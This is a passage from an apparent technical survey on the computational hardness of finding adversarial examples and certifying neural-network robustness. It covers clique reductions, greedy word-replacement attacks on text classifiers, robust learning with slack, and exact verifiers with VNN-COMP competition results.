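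If a clique exists, setting the inputs to its numbers brings every term to its peak, and f equals T. Conversely, if f exceeds T − 1 somewhere, every term is positive there. Each input then lies within ⅛ of some point's number, so the sum of any two inputs lies within ¼ of the sum of the two points' numbers. The stripe can be positive there only if an edge joins the two points, since the sums for all other edges are at least 1 away. The picked points therefore form a clique, so without a clique, f is at most T − 1 everywhere.

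In an example with three colours A, B and C, the points a₁ and a₂ have the numbers 1 and 2, b₁ and b₂ have 4 and 8, and c has 13. Edges join a₁ to b₂, a₁ to c, b₂ to c, and a₂ to b₁. At the input (1, 8, 13), all three spikes are at their peak, and the pairwise sums 9, 14 and 21 all belong to edges, so f = T = 6. Without the edge between a₁ and b₂, there would be no stripe at 9, and f would be 5 at this input.

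In their 2026 paper, Froese and colleagues conclude that approximating the maximum of such a network over a box within any factor is hard, as is approximating the Lipschitz constant if the network has one more hidden layer. The corresponding result for budgets follows from the same construction, though they do not state it. Let the score be

g = T − ½ − f.

At the origin, f is 0, so the score is T − ½ and the label is +1. If a clique exists, the score falls to −½ at an input whose coordinates are at most N³, where N is the number of points in the graph. If none exists, the score is at least ½ everywhere.

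Therefore, either an adversarial example lies within ℓ∞ distance N³ of the origin or none exists. No finite γ makes the relaxed problem tractable for all these networks unless P = NP, as with the quartic classifiers of an earlier section. The argument also works for ℓ1 and ℓ2, with a larger budget that is still polynomial in N.

This also limits certificates. A polynomial-time verifier that issues only true certificates must fail to certify some networks whose label never changes at any distance, because otherwise one could use it to determine whether a clique exists. The survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) attributes the current focus on incomplete verification, which leaves some robust inputs uncertified, to the NP-completeness of complete verification.

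### Enumeration for networks with few inputs

If a network has very few inputs and layers, exact verification is feasible and no budget factor is needed. In a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of n units, each unit switches on or off across a hyperplane, and the n hyperplanes divide the input space into O(nᵈ) regions. Inside a region the score is linear, so a linear program finds its lowest value in the part of the region that lies within the box. The lowest value over all regions gives either an attack or a certificate.

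Each further hidden layer can split every region into O(nᵈ) smaller ones. Froese and colleagues show in the same 2026 paper that the total time is n^((ℓ−1)d) times a polynomial in the size of the input, where n is the largest number of units in a layer and ℓ counts the hidden layers and the output layer. A network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 1,024 units has at most 524,801 regions. With 784 inputs, as in the experiment on handwritten digits, the number can be close to 2¹⁰²⁴.

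Even when the budget is relaxed by any finite factor, there is probably no algorithm that keeps d out of the exponent of n by running in time equal to some function of d multiplied by a fixed power of the network's size. The clique network has only k inputs, so by the derivation above, such an algorithm would find k-coloured cliques in a time of the same form. That problem is W[1]-hard, and researchers widely believe that no W[1]-hard problem has an algorithm of this kind.

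Froese and colleagues also show that enumeration is essentially optimal if the exponential time hypothesis holds. They prove that when depth is unlimited, deciding whether a network ever has a positive output is NP-hard even with a single input.

### Budgets that count changed words

A budget can also limit how many features change, regardless of how much each one changes. This suits text, where an attacker replaces words. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) allows at most m replacements and gives each word a short list of alternatives. For a set S of words, f(S) is the highest score the attacker can get for the target label by changing only words in S. Finding the best set of at most m words is NP-hard, even for some convex scores.

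A greedy attack replaces one word at a time, always picking the one that raises the score most. The function f is submodular if adding a word to a set never raises the score by more than adding it to a subset of that set. If f is submodular, the attack achieves after m steps at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest increase that m words can produce. This guarantee assumes that the attacker can compute f(S), which may be difficult because it requires finding the best combination of replacements within S.

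Achieving 63% of the best increase in score may not flip the label, just as 88% of the best drop was not enough in the maximum-cut example. The attacker can instead relax the budget and keep replacing words. Suppose replacing some m words would raise the score to the threshold where the label flips. At every step, at least one of those replacements closes at least 1/m of the remaining gap, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After s steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/m)ˢ times its original size G, which is less than G·e^(−s/m). If all scores are whole numbers, the attack reaches the threshold after about m·ln G steps, so the budget factor is about ln G.

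Laurence Wolsey (1982) introduced this argument, and *Few Cuts Meet Many Point Sets* (2018) gives a short version. For scores that are not whole numbers, *Submodular Cost Submodular Cover with an Approximate Oracle* (2019) reports Wolsey's factor of 1 + ln(α/β), where α is the largest increase from a single word and β is the smallest nonzero increase that adding another word can give during the greedy run.

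Stopping slightly short of the threshold removes the dependence on these increments. According to *Bicriteria Approximation Algorithms for the Submodular Cover Problem* (2023), reaching a fraction 1 − ε of the required increase takes at most about ln(1/ε) times the optimal number of changes. For m = 5 and ε = 0.01, 23 words are enough. If the greedy attack has not achieved 99% of the required increase by then, its failure certifies that changing five words cannot flip the label. The outcome is undecided only if the attack ends between 99% and 100% of the required increase.

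The logarithmic factor is necessary even for submodular scores. In the set-cover network with inputs of 0 or 1, the number of covered elements is a submodular score with threshold n. *Interactive Submodular Set Cover* (2010) notes that the greedy guarantee matches the hardness limit of (1 − o(1)) ln n up to lower-order terms.

Few text classifiers have provably submodular scores. Lei and colleagues prove the property for a simplified convolutional network in which the windows of words do not overlap, the output weights are nonnegative and no replacement lowers any filter's response. They also prove it for a recurrent network with one hidden unit, positive weights and a concave activation function, which excludes ReLU. Their experiments used more complex networks, including a convolutional network with dropout, which randomly switches off some units, and a recurrent network with 512 hidden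 units.

They compared the plain greedy attack with a variant that uses the gradient to select up to five words at a time and then tries all combinations of their replacements. The table gives the success rates against the convolutional network when the attacker could replace up to 20% of the words:

| Texts | Plain greedy attack | Gradient-guided variant |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 28.4% | 45.4% |
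| Emails | 24.9% | 45.3% |
| Yelp reviews | 45.0% | 55.9% |

The variant also took a fifth to a third of the time. Lei and colleagues attribute its advantage partly to the dropout, whose noise can hide the effect of a single word. Another possible reason is that some words raise the score only in combination, which would violate submodularity. *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs* (2022) describes its attack objective as only weakly submodular.

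### Random and trained networks

The hardness results concern the worst case. A clique network has narrow spikes at carefully chosen positions, and the proofs give no reason to think that training produces such a network.

Networks with random weights are easy to attack. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proves that one gradient step is enough with high probability when the network has one hidden layer. For an input x with d coordinates, the step has an ℓ2 length of roughly ‖x‖/√d, which is 1/28 of the input's length when d = 784. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that a similar step also works on random networks with more layers. These theorems show that attacks are easy to find but provide no certificates, and they assume random weights,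 which training changes.

For a trained network, the ratio between the smallest known attack and the largest certified distance takes the place of γ, although nothing guarantees its size in advance. Weng and colleagues measured both distances under ℓ∞ for 100 images per network, with a random target label for each image. Their certificates come from linear bounds on each ReLU unit. The table gives the average distances, and its layer counts include the output layer:

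| Network | Certified distance | Exact radius | Attack | Attack ÷ certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 layers, 20 units each | 0.0309 | 0.0777 | 0.0806 | 2.6 |
| Digits, 3 layers, 20 units each | 0.0229 | 0.0682 | 0.0811 | 3.5 |
| Digits, 2 layers, 1,024 units each | 0.0308 | Not feasible | 0.1291 | 4.2 |
| Digits, 4 layers, 1,024 units each | 0.0082 | Not feasible | 0.1303 | 16 |
| Colour photographs, 6 layers, 2,048 units each | 0.0009 | Not feasible | 0.0187 | 21 |

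On the two small networks, the attacks found perturbations that were on average only 4% and 19% larger than the exact radius, so most of the gap came from the certificates. On the larger networks the exact radius is unknown, so the gap could come from weak certificates, weak attacks or both.

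## Training a classifier with an approximate attack

The previous sections describe attacks on a fixed classifier. Awasthi and colleagues also use their attack to train classifiers that resist small changes. They measure success by the robust error at radius δ, which is the probability that a random example can be changed by at most δ so that the classifier mislabels it.

An algorithm γ-approximately robustly learns a class of classifiers if, for every distribution of examples on which some classifier in the class has zero robust error at radius δ, it outputs with high probability a classifier from the same class whose robust error at radius δ/γ is at most ε. The algorithm must run in polynomial time and use polynomially many examples. For example, if some classifier in the class has zero robust error at radius 0.1, an algorithm with γ = 4 and ε = 0.05 will, with high probability, find one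 that an adversary limited to radius 0.025 can fool on at most 5% of examples.

### Attacks as constraints on the coefficients

A quadratic score is linear in its coefficients, although it isn't linear in the input. With one feature, the score is g(x) = ax² + bx + c, and at x = 0.6 it equals 0.36a + 0.6b + c. With 784 features there are 308,505 coefficients. If the training inputs are x₁, …, xₘ with labels y₁, …, yₘ, the coefficients have to satisfy

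yᵢ · g(xᵢ + z) > 0 for every i and every z within δ.

Each choice of i and z gives one linear inequality, so the solutions form a convex set. There are infinitely many inequalities, and checking them all exactly is the NP-hard attack problem. The ellipsoid method, a classical algorithm for convex problems, only needs a separation oracle, which is a subroutine that finds one violated inequality. The approximate attack can serve as this oracle:

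1. The method keeps an ellipsoid that contains solutions, if there are any, and takes its centre as the candidate classifier.
2. If the candidate mislabels a training input, the inequality for that input with z = 0 is violated.
3. Otherwise, the method runs the approximate attack on the candidate at every training input, with the reduced budget δ/γ.
4. If the attack finds an adversarial example xᵢ + ẑ, the change ẑ is at most γ · δ/γ = δ. Every solution satisfies the inequality for i and ẑ, but the candidate does not.
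5. After a violated inequality, the method discards the part of the ellipsoid on the wrong side, encloses the rest in a smaller ellipsoid and returns to the first step.
6. If the attack certifies every training input, the candidate has no adversarial example within δ/γ of any of them, and the method stops.

For example, take the training input 1 with label +1, δ = 0.5 and the candidate x² − 0.5. The candidate's score at 1 is 0.5, but changing the input by −0.4 lowers the score to −0.14. Every solution must have a positive score at 0.6, so its coefficients must satisfy 0.36a + 0.6b + c > 0. The candidate's coefficients (1, 0, −0.5) violate this constraint.

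Gap-zone attacks, whose size is between δ/γ and δ, are still useful for training, although they made single answers ambiguous. Each one gives an inequality that every solution satisfies. The attack is randomized, but making it reliable enough for all the steps and training inputs only multiplies the number of draws by a logarithmic factor.

(Awasthi and colleagues write the program slightly differently, with an extra variable for each training input that bounds how far the score can drop around it.)

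The method works for any class of polynomial classifiers that has an approximate attack and is closed under adding, scaling and shifting the scores. The factor is γ = 1 for linear classifiers and γ = O(√(log n)) for quadratic ones. For quadratic classifiers with 784 features, the earlier rounding calculation gives γ = 4.6. Scores made up of linear terms and products of adjacent pixels also form a closed class, so their factor of 2.7 carries over to training.

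The scores of ReLU networks, however, aren't linear in the hidden layer's weights, and Awasthi and colleagues note that applying the method directly doesn't produce a convex set. Training with PGD also uses attacks to correct the classifier, but without convexity, the corrections aren't guaranteed to lead to a robust network.

In *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise*, Montasser, Goel and colleagues (2020) extend the result for linear classifiers to many other kinds of change, such as translations and rotations of an image. The training algorithm needs an efficient way to tell whether a point belongs to the set of allowed changes and, if not, to find a hyperplane that separates it from the set. The paper also proves a partial converse, that without an efficient approximate version of this test, one cannot efficiently check whether a given linear classifier is robust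 at a given input.

### The cost in steps and examples

A polynomial-time algorithm can still take far too long to run. The version of the ellipsoid method that Montasser and colleagues use calls its oracle on the order of D²b times, where D is the number of coefficients and b is the number of bits needed to write down the solutions and the data. For quadratics in 784 features, D² alone is about 95 billion, and each call may require solving an SDP for every training input.

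The classifier must also be robust on new inputs, so the training set must be large enough. The required size depends on the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. For polynomial scores, this is at most the number of coefficients. Under the bound that Awasthi and colleagues use, quadratics in 784 features need about 5.5 billion examples to reach a robust error of 10%. A quadratic score that multiplies only adjacent pixels has 2,297 coefficients and needs about 32 million examples.

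These figures may be too low. The bound comes from a result by Daniel Cullina and coauthors about linear classifiers, which assumes that the allowed changes are the same around every input. Awasthi and colleagues apply it to quadratics by treating each product xᵢxⱼ as a separate feature. However, how much an adversary can change a product depends on the input, so the result doesn't apply directly. General bounds for sets defined by polynomial formulas still give a sample size polynomial in n, which is enough for the theorem.

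### Why quadratics are hard to train robustly

The attack problem for quadratics is NP-hard, but this alone doesn't make training hard. If the training set has only one example, the classifier that always outputs that example's label is perfectly robust. With more examples, there may still be a quadratic that fits them and is easy to certify. To prove that training is hard, Awasthi and colleagues choose the examples so that only one quadratic can fit them.

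The construction starts from Quadratic Programming, stated here as deciding whether a sum p(x) of terms aᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ exceeds a number β at some point whose coordinates are all ±1. The classifier has one additional feature t, and its intended score is t − p(x). The training examples come in pairs on either side of the surface t = p(x). Each pair is built from a random point on the surface. Moving every feature by δ in the direction that raises the score gives an example labeled +1, and moving every feature by δ in the opposite direction gives an example labeled −1.

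Suppose that p(x) = x₁x₂ and δ = 0.1, and take the surface point (5, 3, 15). The two examples are (4.9, 2.9, 15.1) with label +1 and (5.1, 3.1, 14.9) with label −1. The boxes of radius 0.1 around them touch only at (5, 3, 15). A robust score can't be negative in the first box or positive in the second, so by continuity it must be zero where they touch. (The budget has to exclude changes of exactly δ, since otherwise the shared point would need both labels.)

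Each pair therefore gives one linear equation for the learner's coefficients. With more than (n + 1)² random pairs, the only solutions are multiples of t − p(x). The last example is x = 0 and t = δ + βδ², with label +1. The adversary can lower t to βδ² and raise p(x) to δ² times the maximum of p over the ±1 points. The intended classifier is robust to this attack if that maximum is below β and fails if it is above β. So an algorithm that finds a perfectly robust quadratic whenever one exists would solve Quadratic Programming.

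The result assumes NP ≠ RP rather than P ≠ NP because the construction and the learner may use randomness. RP is the class of problems that can be solved by a fast randomized algorithm that may sometimes miss a "yes" answer but never gives a false one. Without an adversary, the learning problem can be solved in polynomial time, because linear programming finds a quadratic that fits the examples.

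For γ > 1, the learner only has to be robust at δ/γ. The smaller boxes of a pair don't touch, which leaves the learner some freedom. Awasthi and colleagues use a different set of O(n²) examples for this case. They conclude that γ must be at least of order √K if approximating Quadratic Programming within a factor K is hard.

The printed proof has a gap. The examples fix each coefficient aᵢⱼ only up to a constant factor, and the proof wrongly assumes that this also fixes the maximum of p up to a constant factor. If the positive coefficients shrink and the negative ones grow, the maximum can fall by much more. Placing pairs of examples farther from the origin closes the gap. At distance s, p(x) is of order s², while the distance needed between the two examples is only of order s, so a larger s determines the coefficients more precisely.

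With the hardness result of Minzer and Zheng, the best γ for learning quadratics is then close to √(log n), as it is for attacks, unless NP has randomized quasi-polynomial algorithms.

Allowing more errors instead of a smaller radius doesn't make training much easier. Awasthi and colleagues prove that, unless NP = RP, no polynomial-time algorithm with γ = 1 can guarantee finding a quadratic with robust error below ¼, even when one with robust error zero exists. Their proof uses n³ pairs of examples and n³ copies of the last example. A classifier that fails on less than a quarter of these 3n³ examples is robust on both examples in enough pairs to determine its coefficients, and on at least one copy of the last example. This construction can't prove hardness for robust errors of ⅓ or more, because a classifier that always outputs +1 fails only on the n³ examples with label −1.

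These proofs apply only to proper learners, which must output a classifier from the given class. Awasthi and colleagues also cite a learning task that is hard for every constant γ under a cryptographic assumption. Sébastien Bubeck and coauthors designed the task to be hard, and it doesn't correspond to a class of classifiers in ordinary use.

### Slack that reduces the number of examples

Slack in the radius can also help when computing time is no concern. *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) reports that earlier work found classes of finite VC dimension that no proper learner can learn robustly, however many examples it has. Improper learners can succeed on these classes, but the known methods are complicated, and the known bounds on the number of examples can be exponential in the VC dimension.

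Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that proper learners can fail even on linear classifiers if the decision boundary must pass within a fixed distance of the origin and the sets of allowed changes have contrived shapes. This failure does not occur for linear classifiers when the sets are ordinary balls of a fixed radius.

Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, relax the learning goal by a tolerance τ > 0. The learner's robust error at radius r may exceed the lowest robust error in the class at the larger radius (1 + τ)r by at most ε. They justify this by arguing that the exact choice of r is somewhat arbitrary.

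Their first algorithm follows a common practice that they call perturb-and-smooth. It replaces each training input with a random point within (1 + τ)r of it, keeps the label and trains an ordinary classifier on the result. To label a new input, it takes a majority vote of this classifier over the ball of radius τr around the input.

Without tolerance, this method can fail on a simple problem. Suppose the inputs are −1 and 1 on a line, with different labels, and the adversary can move each by any distance less than 1. The only robust threshold is 0, but a random perturbed input equals 0 with probability zero, so training never finds it. With τ = 0.1, the comparison classifier must be robust at radius 1.1. It can do this without errors only if the two inputs are at least 2.2 apart, say at −1.1 and 1.1. Any threshold between −0.1 and 0.1 is then robust at radius 1, and with enough examples the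 method finds one.

In n dimensions, the voting ball occupies a fraction (τ/(1 + τ))ⁿ of the larger ball. If the trained classifier's errors fill less than a third of this fraction of the larger ball, they fill less than a third of every voting ball around a point within r, so the vote is correct. Ordinary training therefore has to reach an extremely small error, which multiplies the number of examples needed by about (1 + 1/τ)ⁿ. With τ = 0.1, this factor is 1,331 for three features and has 817 digits for 784 features.

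A second algorithm in the same paper reduces this factor to about n·log(1 + 1/τ), or roughly 1,900 for 784 features. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of examples needed is this factor times the VC dimension, divided by ε. The algorithm uses boosting, which combines many classifiers by majority vote. The error falls exponentially with the number of classifiers, so a moderate number is enough to reach the tiny error that smoothing needs. The algorithm also works when no classifier in the class is perfectly robust, but the number of examples then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

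Bhattacharjee and colleagues obtain a similar bound with a simpler, proper method. It picks a random radius slightly larger than the target, then chooses a classifier from the class to minimize the robust training error at that radius. Randomness helps because the smallest achievable error can jump at certain radii. This error never decreases as the radius grows and stays between 0 and 1, so large jumps are rare, and a random radius probably avoids them.

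The proof assumes that every point lies in a ball of some fixed radius that gets a single label. If a classifier errs at one point, it therefore errs on a whole ball, so checking a sufficiently fine finite grid can detect the error. This assumption excludes decision regions with sharp corners or very thin parts.

Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025) remove the assumption in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*. If a perfectly robust classifier exists at radius (1 + τ)r, it is enough to find a classifier that is robust on the training set at that radius and smooth it by majority vote as before.

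A variant for the general case uses a grid so fine that every point lies within τr of a grid point. It trains a classifier to make as few errors as possible on the grid points within (1 + τ)r of the training inputs, then gives each new input the label that the trained classifier assigns to the nearest grid point. If the resulting classifier errs at a point within r of an input, the trained classifier also errs at the grid point nearest to that point, which lies within (1 + τ)r of the input.

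Neither output has to belong to the original class. The 2025 paper proves that no proper learner, meaning one that must output a member of the class, succeeds on certain classes of VC dimension 1, even with tolerance.

### Computing time and examples

Both kinds of slack compare the learner with a classifier that is robust at a larger radius, and γ corresponds to 1 + τ, but they serve different purposes. In the algorithm of Awasthi and colleagues, slack reduces computing time. With unlimited time, a learner could solve the convex program exactly and have γ = 1, without needing more examples. For quadratics, γ has to grow with the number of features under the assumptions above.

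Tolerance reduces the number of examples needed and allows simpler methods, and τ can be any positive number. In the later bounds, halving τ adds only about 0.7n to the factor n·log(1 + 1/τ). But the methods of 2022 and 2025 assume a subroutine that minimizes the robust error on the training set. For quadratics, this subroutine would have to solve the NP-hard problem of the previous subsections. The finite grid doesn't make it practical either, because for 784 features and τ = 0.1, the bound on the number of grid points per training input has more than 1,700 digits.

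The two can be combined for quadratics. Suppose some quadratic is perfectly robust at radius γ(1 + τ)r. The ellipsoid method with the approximate attack finds a quadratic that is robust on the training set at radius (1 + τ)r, and majority voting turns it into a classifier with small robust error at radius r. The 2025 paper's sample bound applies, so this approach doesn't depend on the doubtful bound for quadratics. The total slack is γ(1 + τ), and the final classifier is not a quadratic.

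### When no classifier is perfectly robust

The ellipsoid method requires that some classifier be perfectly robust on the training set. A single mislabelled example can rule this out. If two training inputs with different labels are less than 2δ apart, their boxes overlap and no classifier is robust at both. Ashtiani and colleagues cite evidence from 2020 that differently labelled inputs are well separated in real datasets, so some robust classifier exists for them. But that classifier may not be linear or quadratic. Awasthi and colleagues leave the case without a perfect classifier to future work.

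Montasser and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for learning robust linear classifiers when each label is flipped independently with a fixed probability below ½. It works for every ℓp norm and needs no slack in the radius. If the label errors can be arbitrary, learning a linear classifier is hard even without adversarial perturbations.

In *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise*, Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020) allow slack in both the radius and the error. In one typical setting, the learner's robust error at radius 0.9r may be up to 1.1 times the best robust error at radius r, plus ε. The inputs are scaled to have norm at most 1. Their algorithm's running time is 2^O(1/r²) · poly(n, 1/ε) for an ℓ2 budget and n^O(1/r²) · poly(1/ε) for an ℓ∞ budget. With r = 0.1, 1/r² is 100, so the ℓ∞ version is far too slow to use.

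The algorithm starts from an online learner, which receives examples one at a time and updates its classifier after each mistake. On examples that some linear classifier labels robustly at radius r, known online learners make at most M mistakes at radius 0.9r, where M is of order 1/r² for ℓ2 and (log n)/r² for ℓ∞. The algorithm repeatedly picks a random training example on which the current classifier fails and passes it to the online learner. As long as the current error is more than 1.1 times that of the best classifier, the best classifier handles at least one in eleven of these failures correctly. A run leads to a good classifier if about M picks in a row are examples that the best classifier handles correctly. The algorithm restarts until a run succeeds, which takes a number of runs exponential in M.

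*Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (2019) had already handled the ℓ2 case with a more complicated algorithm and left open how much faster improper learners could be.

Diakonikolas and colleagues also argued that the ℓ∞ running time is nearly optimal for proper learners. Their proof assumes the gap exponential time hypothesis, under which even an approximate version of the satisfiability problem 3SAT takes exponential time. This hypothesis implies the ordinary exponential time hypothesis, so the refutations of October 2026 disprove it as well. The proof therefore no longer supports the lower bound or the conclusion that ℓ∞ budgets are harder than ℓ2 budgets. Even under the hypothesis, the bound applied only when the slack was small. Diakonikolas and colleagues left open whether a learner could be much faster if it needed to be robust only at a tenth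 of the radius, which corresponds to γ = 10.

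## Comparison with exact verification and with bounds that carry no factor

Any ReLU network can be verified exactly by trying every combination of on/off states of its hidden units, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of units. Exact verifiers organize this search so that they can skip most combinations. Fast one-sided bounds give valid certificates in polynomial time without a search, but there is no limit on how far the certified distance can fall short of r₀.

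### Case splits and integer programs

The two-unit network from the section on the semidefinite attack has the score

f(x) = 1 − 2·max(0, x₁) + 2·max(0, x₁ + 0.1x₂)

and an exact radius of 5 at the origin. The SDP certified it up to 0.91, and between 0.91 and 5 it gave neither a certificate nor an attack. A case split on the first unit is enough to settle these budgets:

- If x₁ ≤ 0, the first unit outputs zero, and the score is at least 1.
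- If x₁ ≥ 0, the first unit outputs x₁. The second unit outputs at least x₁ + 0.1x₂, so the score is at least 1 + 0.2x₂, which is at least 1 − 0.2δ.

Both bounds are positive for every budget below 5. The second unit needs no split because it hinders the adversary. In any network with one hidden layer, fixing the states of the helping units leaves a linear program, so with m helping units there are at most 2ᵐ cases.

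An integer program expresses the same choice in algebra. Suppose that a unit's input t stays between l < 0 and u > 0 for every change within the budget. Let s be a variable that can only be 0 or 1, and require the unit's output a to satisfy

a ≥ 0, a ≥ t, a ≤ us and a ≤ t − l(1 − s).

These conditions force a = t when s = 1 and a = 0 when s = 0. All other relations in the network are linear, so finding the lowest score in the box is a mixed-integer linear program, which general-purpose commercial solvers can handle. Units whose input keeps the same sign throughout the box need no s.

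Exact verifiers were very slow at first. Weng and colleagues report that Reluplex, a 2017 verifier that splits on a unit's state only when necessary, could take a few hours to verify a single input on a network with 5 input units and 300 hidden units.

### Fast bounds from straight lines

If s can take any value between 0 and 1, the four conditions reduce to three:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ t and a ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l).

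These conditions enclose a triangle in a plot of a against t, with an upper edge from (l, 0) to (u, u). Finding the lowest score subject to these conditions is a linear program.

Fast-Lin, which Weng and colleagues published in 2018, does not need to solve the linear program. It keeps the upper edge and replaces the two lower edges with a parallel line through the origin, a ≥ ut/(u − l). Working back from the output, it replaces each unit with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the unit's weight, until only a linear function of the input remains. The sign rule for linear classifiers then gives the lowest value of this function in the box.

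In the two-unit network, both lines have slope ½. The first unit outputs at most ½(x₁ + δ) and the second at least ½(x₁ + 0.1x₂), so

f(x) ≥ 1 − (x₁ + δ) + (x₁ + 0.1x₂) = 1 − δ + 0.1x₂ ≥ 1 − 1.1δ.

This certifies the origin up to 1/1.1, or 0.91, the same distance as the SDP.

On small networks, Fast-Lin and a companion method certified radii within a factor of 2 to 3 of the exact radii from Reluplex, and ran over 10,000 times faster. On larger networks, their bounds were usually within about 10% of those from linear programming, and the two methods ran 33 to 14,000 times faster. Certifying networks with more than 10,000 units took tens of seconds on a single processor core.

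These measured ratios don't carry over to other networks. If we replace the weight 0.1 in the two-unit network with a smaller number κ, Fast-Lin falls as far short of the exact radius as the SDP does. With κ = 0.001, the certified distance is 0.999 and the exact radius is 500.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Better lines would not improve the bound in this example. The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the graph of max(0, t) between l and u, so no method that relaxes each unit separately to a convex set can give a tighter bound than the linear program over the triangles. For the two-unit network, the program's minimum is also 1 − 1.1δ. It occurs at the input (0.1δ, −δ), where the relaxation allows the first unit to output 0.55δ although its true output is 0.1δ.

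Hadi Salman and coauthors named this limit the convex relaxation barrier in 2019. They solved the linear programs for trained networks and found that even the best relaxation of this kind closed little of the gap between certificates and attacks.

Verifiers can get past the barrier by relaxing several units jointly. SDPs use the inner products between units, and some verifiers add linear inequalities that link the states of several units. In the two-unit network, the SDP still certifies only the same distance as the triangle relaxation, but a single case split gives the exact radius for every κ.

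### Branch and bound

The most successful exact verifiers combine case splits with fast linear bounds. One of them is α,β-CROWN, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe as linear bound propagation on graphics processors combined with branch and bound. A typical run goes as follows:

1. An attack such as PGD searches for an adversarial example. If it finds one, the run ends.
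2. Linear bounds give a lower limit on the score in the whole box. If the limit is positive, it is a certificate.
3. Otherwise the verifier picks a unit that can be on or off and creates one branch for each state.
4. It computes new bounds in both branches and discards every branch whose limit is positive.
5. It splits the remaining branches again. If none remain, the network is robust within the budget.

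The letter α stands for the slopes of the lower lines. Any line αt with α between 0 and 1 lies below max(0, t), so the verifier can adjust the slopes by gradient ascent to raise the bound. In the branch x₁ ≥ 0 of the two-unit network, Fast-Lin's rule sets the second unit's slope to 0.917, which gives the bound 1 − 0.35δ, positive up to δ = 2.86. A slope of 1 raises the bound to 1 − 0.2δ, which is positive up to δ = 5.

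The multipliers β take the splits into account. A branch that requires some unit's input t to be at least zero is usually not a box, so the sign rule doesn't apply to it. But for any β ≥ 0, the score in that branch is at least the score minus βt, so a lower bound on this difference over the whole box also holds for the score in the branch. The verifier adjusts β together with α.

If an exact verifier runs out of time, it returns neither an attack nor a certificate, an outcome the relaxed problem doesn't allow. The lowest limit among the remaining branches still bounds the score, but it isn't positive, so it doesn't certify the budget. The user can only allow more time or try a smaller budget.

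### Competition results

VNN-COMP, an annual competition that began in 2020, now tests verifiers on equal-cost cloud computers. Each task consists of a network, a property to verify and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points, a timeout earns none and a wrong answer loses 150, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if its guesses are right more than 93.75% of the time.

In 2025, α,β-CROWN came first. It solved 2,575 of the 2,699 tasks in the main part of the competition, or 95%. The table compares it with PyRAT, which came third, on tasks from the main part and from an additional track:

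| Classification task | Network | Time limit per task | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision warnings | 300 units | 116 s | 186 of 186 | 185 of 186 |
| Sentences, as 30 numbers each | 128 hidden units | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 | 978 of 1,080 |
| Photographs, 10 classes | Vision transformers, about 70,000 parameters | 100 s | 125 of 200 | 83 of 200 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 100 s | 129 of 200 | 86 of 200 |
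| Photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million parameters | 100 s | 175 of 200 | 103 of 200 |
| Photographs, VGG-16 | 138 million parameters | 6 hours at most for all 18 | 18 of 18 | 14 of 18 |

The aircraft networks are as large as those on which Reluplex sometimes needed hours. Some of the VGG-16 tasks change only a single pixel, so the success on them is less impressive than the network's size suggests. The shares for the other photographs understate what the verifiers can do, because the organizers of these benchmarks had removed images that a simple linear bound could certify. For the transformers, they had also removed images on which PGD succeeded within 1,000 restarts.

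One benchmark encodes random 3SAT formulas with up to 100 variables in networks with one hidden layer, much like the constructions in hardness proofs. Three verifiers solved all 100 tasks, so NP-hardness doesn't prevent exact answers at this size.

Another benchmark rewrites networks so that they compute the same function, and therefore have the same exact radii, but have more units that can switch on or off within the budget. This makes verification harder, so an exact verifier's running time depends on how the network is written as well as on the function it computes. On a mixture of original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN solved 171 of 220 tasks and PyRAT solved 77.

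The 2026 competition was larger, with 3,373 tasks in the main part and an average time limit of about 140 seconds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won again. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry that runs PGD, then linear bounds, and stops if both fail, came ninth out of thirteen. It placed ahead of some tools that split cases, although it entered more benchmarks than they did.

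### False certificates

An exact verifier is exact only if its code is correct and rounding errors don't affect the result. The α,β-CROWN team built a benchmark to test this, which had 50 tasks in 2025. Each task has a hidden counterexample that PGD is unlikely to find, so a claim of robustness is wrong, probably because of a bug. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples. NeuralSAT found 30 and wrongly certified 12 of the other tasks, and CORA found none and wrongly certified 18.

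Rounding determined whether these 30 answers counted as wrong. Kaulen and colleagues scored the competition twice, because some counterexamples violated the property on one computer but not on another. When a counterexample had to violate the property on the organizers' computer with no tolerance, the 30 false certificates earned points. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, they counted as errors. On the benchmark of photographs with 100 classes, the same change turned 19 certificates from NNV into errors and moved it from first place to last. NNV also has a statistical mode for large networks, which gives only probabilistic guarantees.

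SobolBox, which searches for violations by sampling and local optimization, gave 437 wrong answers under the tolerant rule. It reports that a property holds when its search finds no violation, which does not prove that none exists.

In 2026 the organizers stopped allowing any tolerance on the input. A counterexample whose output misses the required range by at most 10⁻⁴ still earns points but doesn't count as evidence against a verifier that certified the property. Ladner and colleagues note that answers very close to the boundary can still depend on how a computer rounds.

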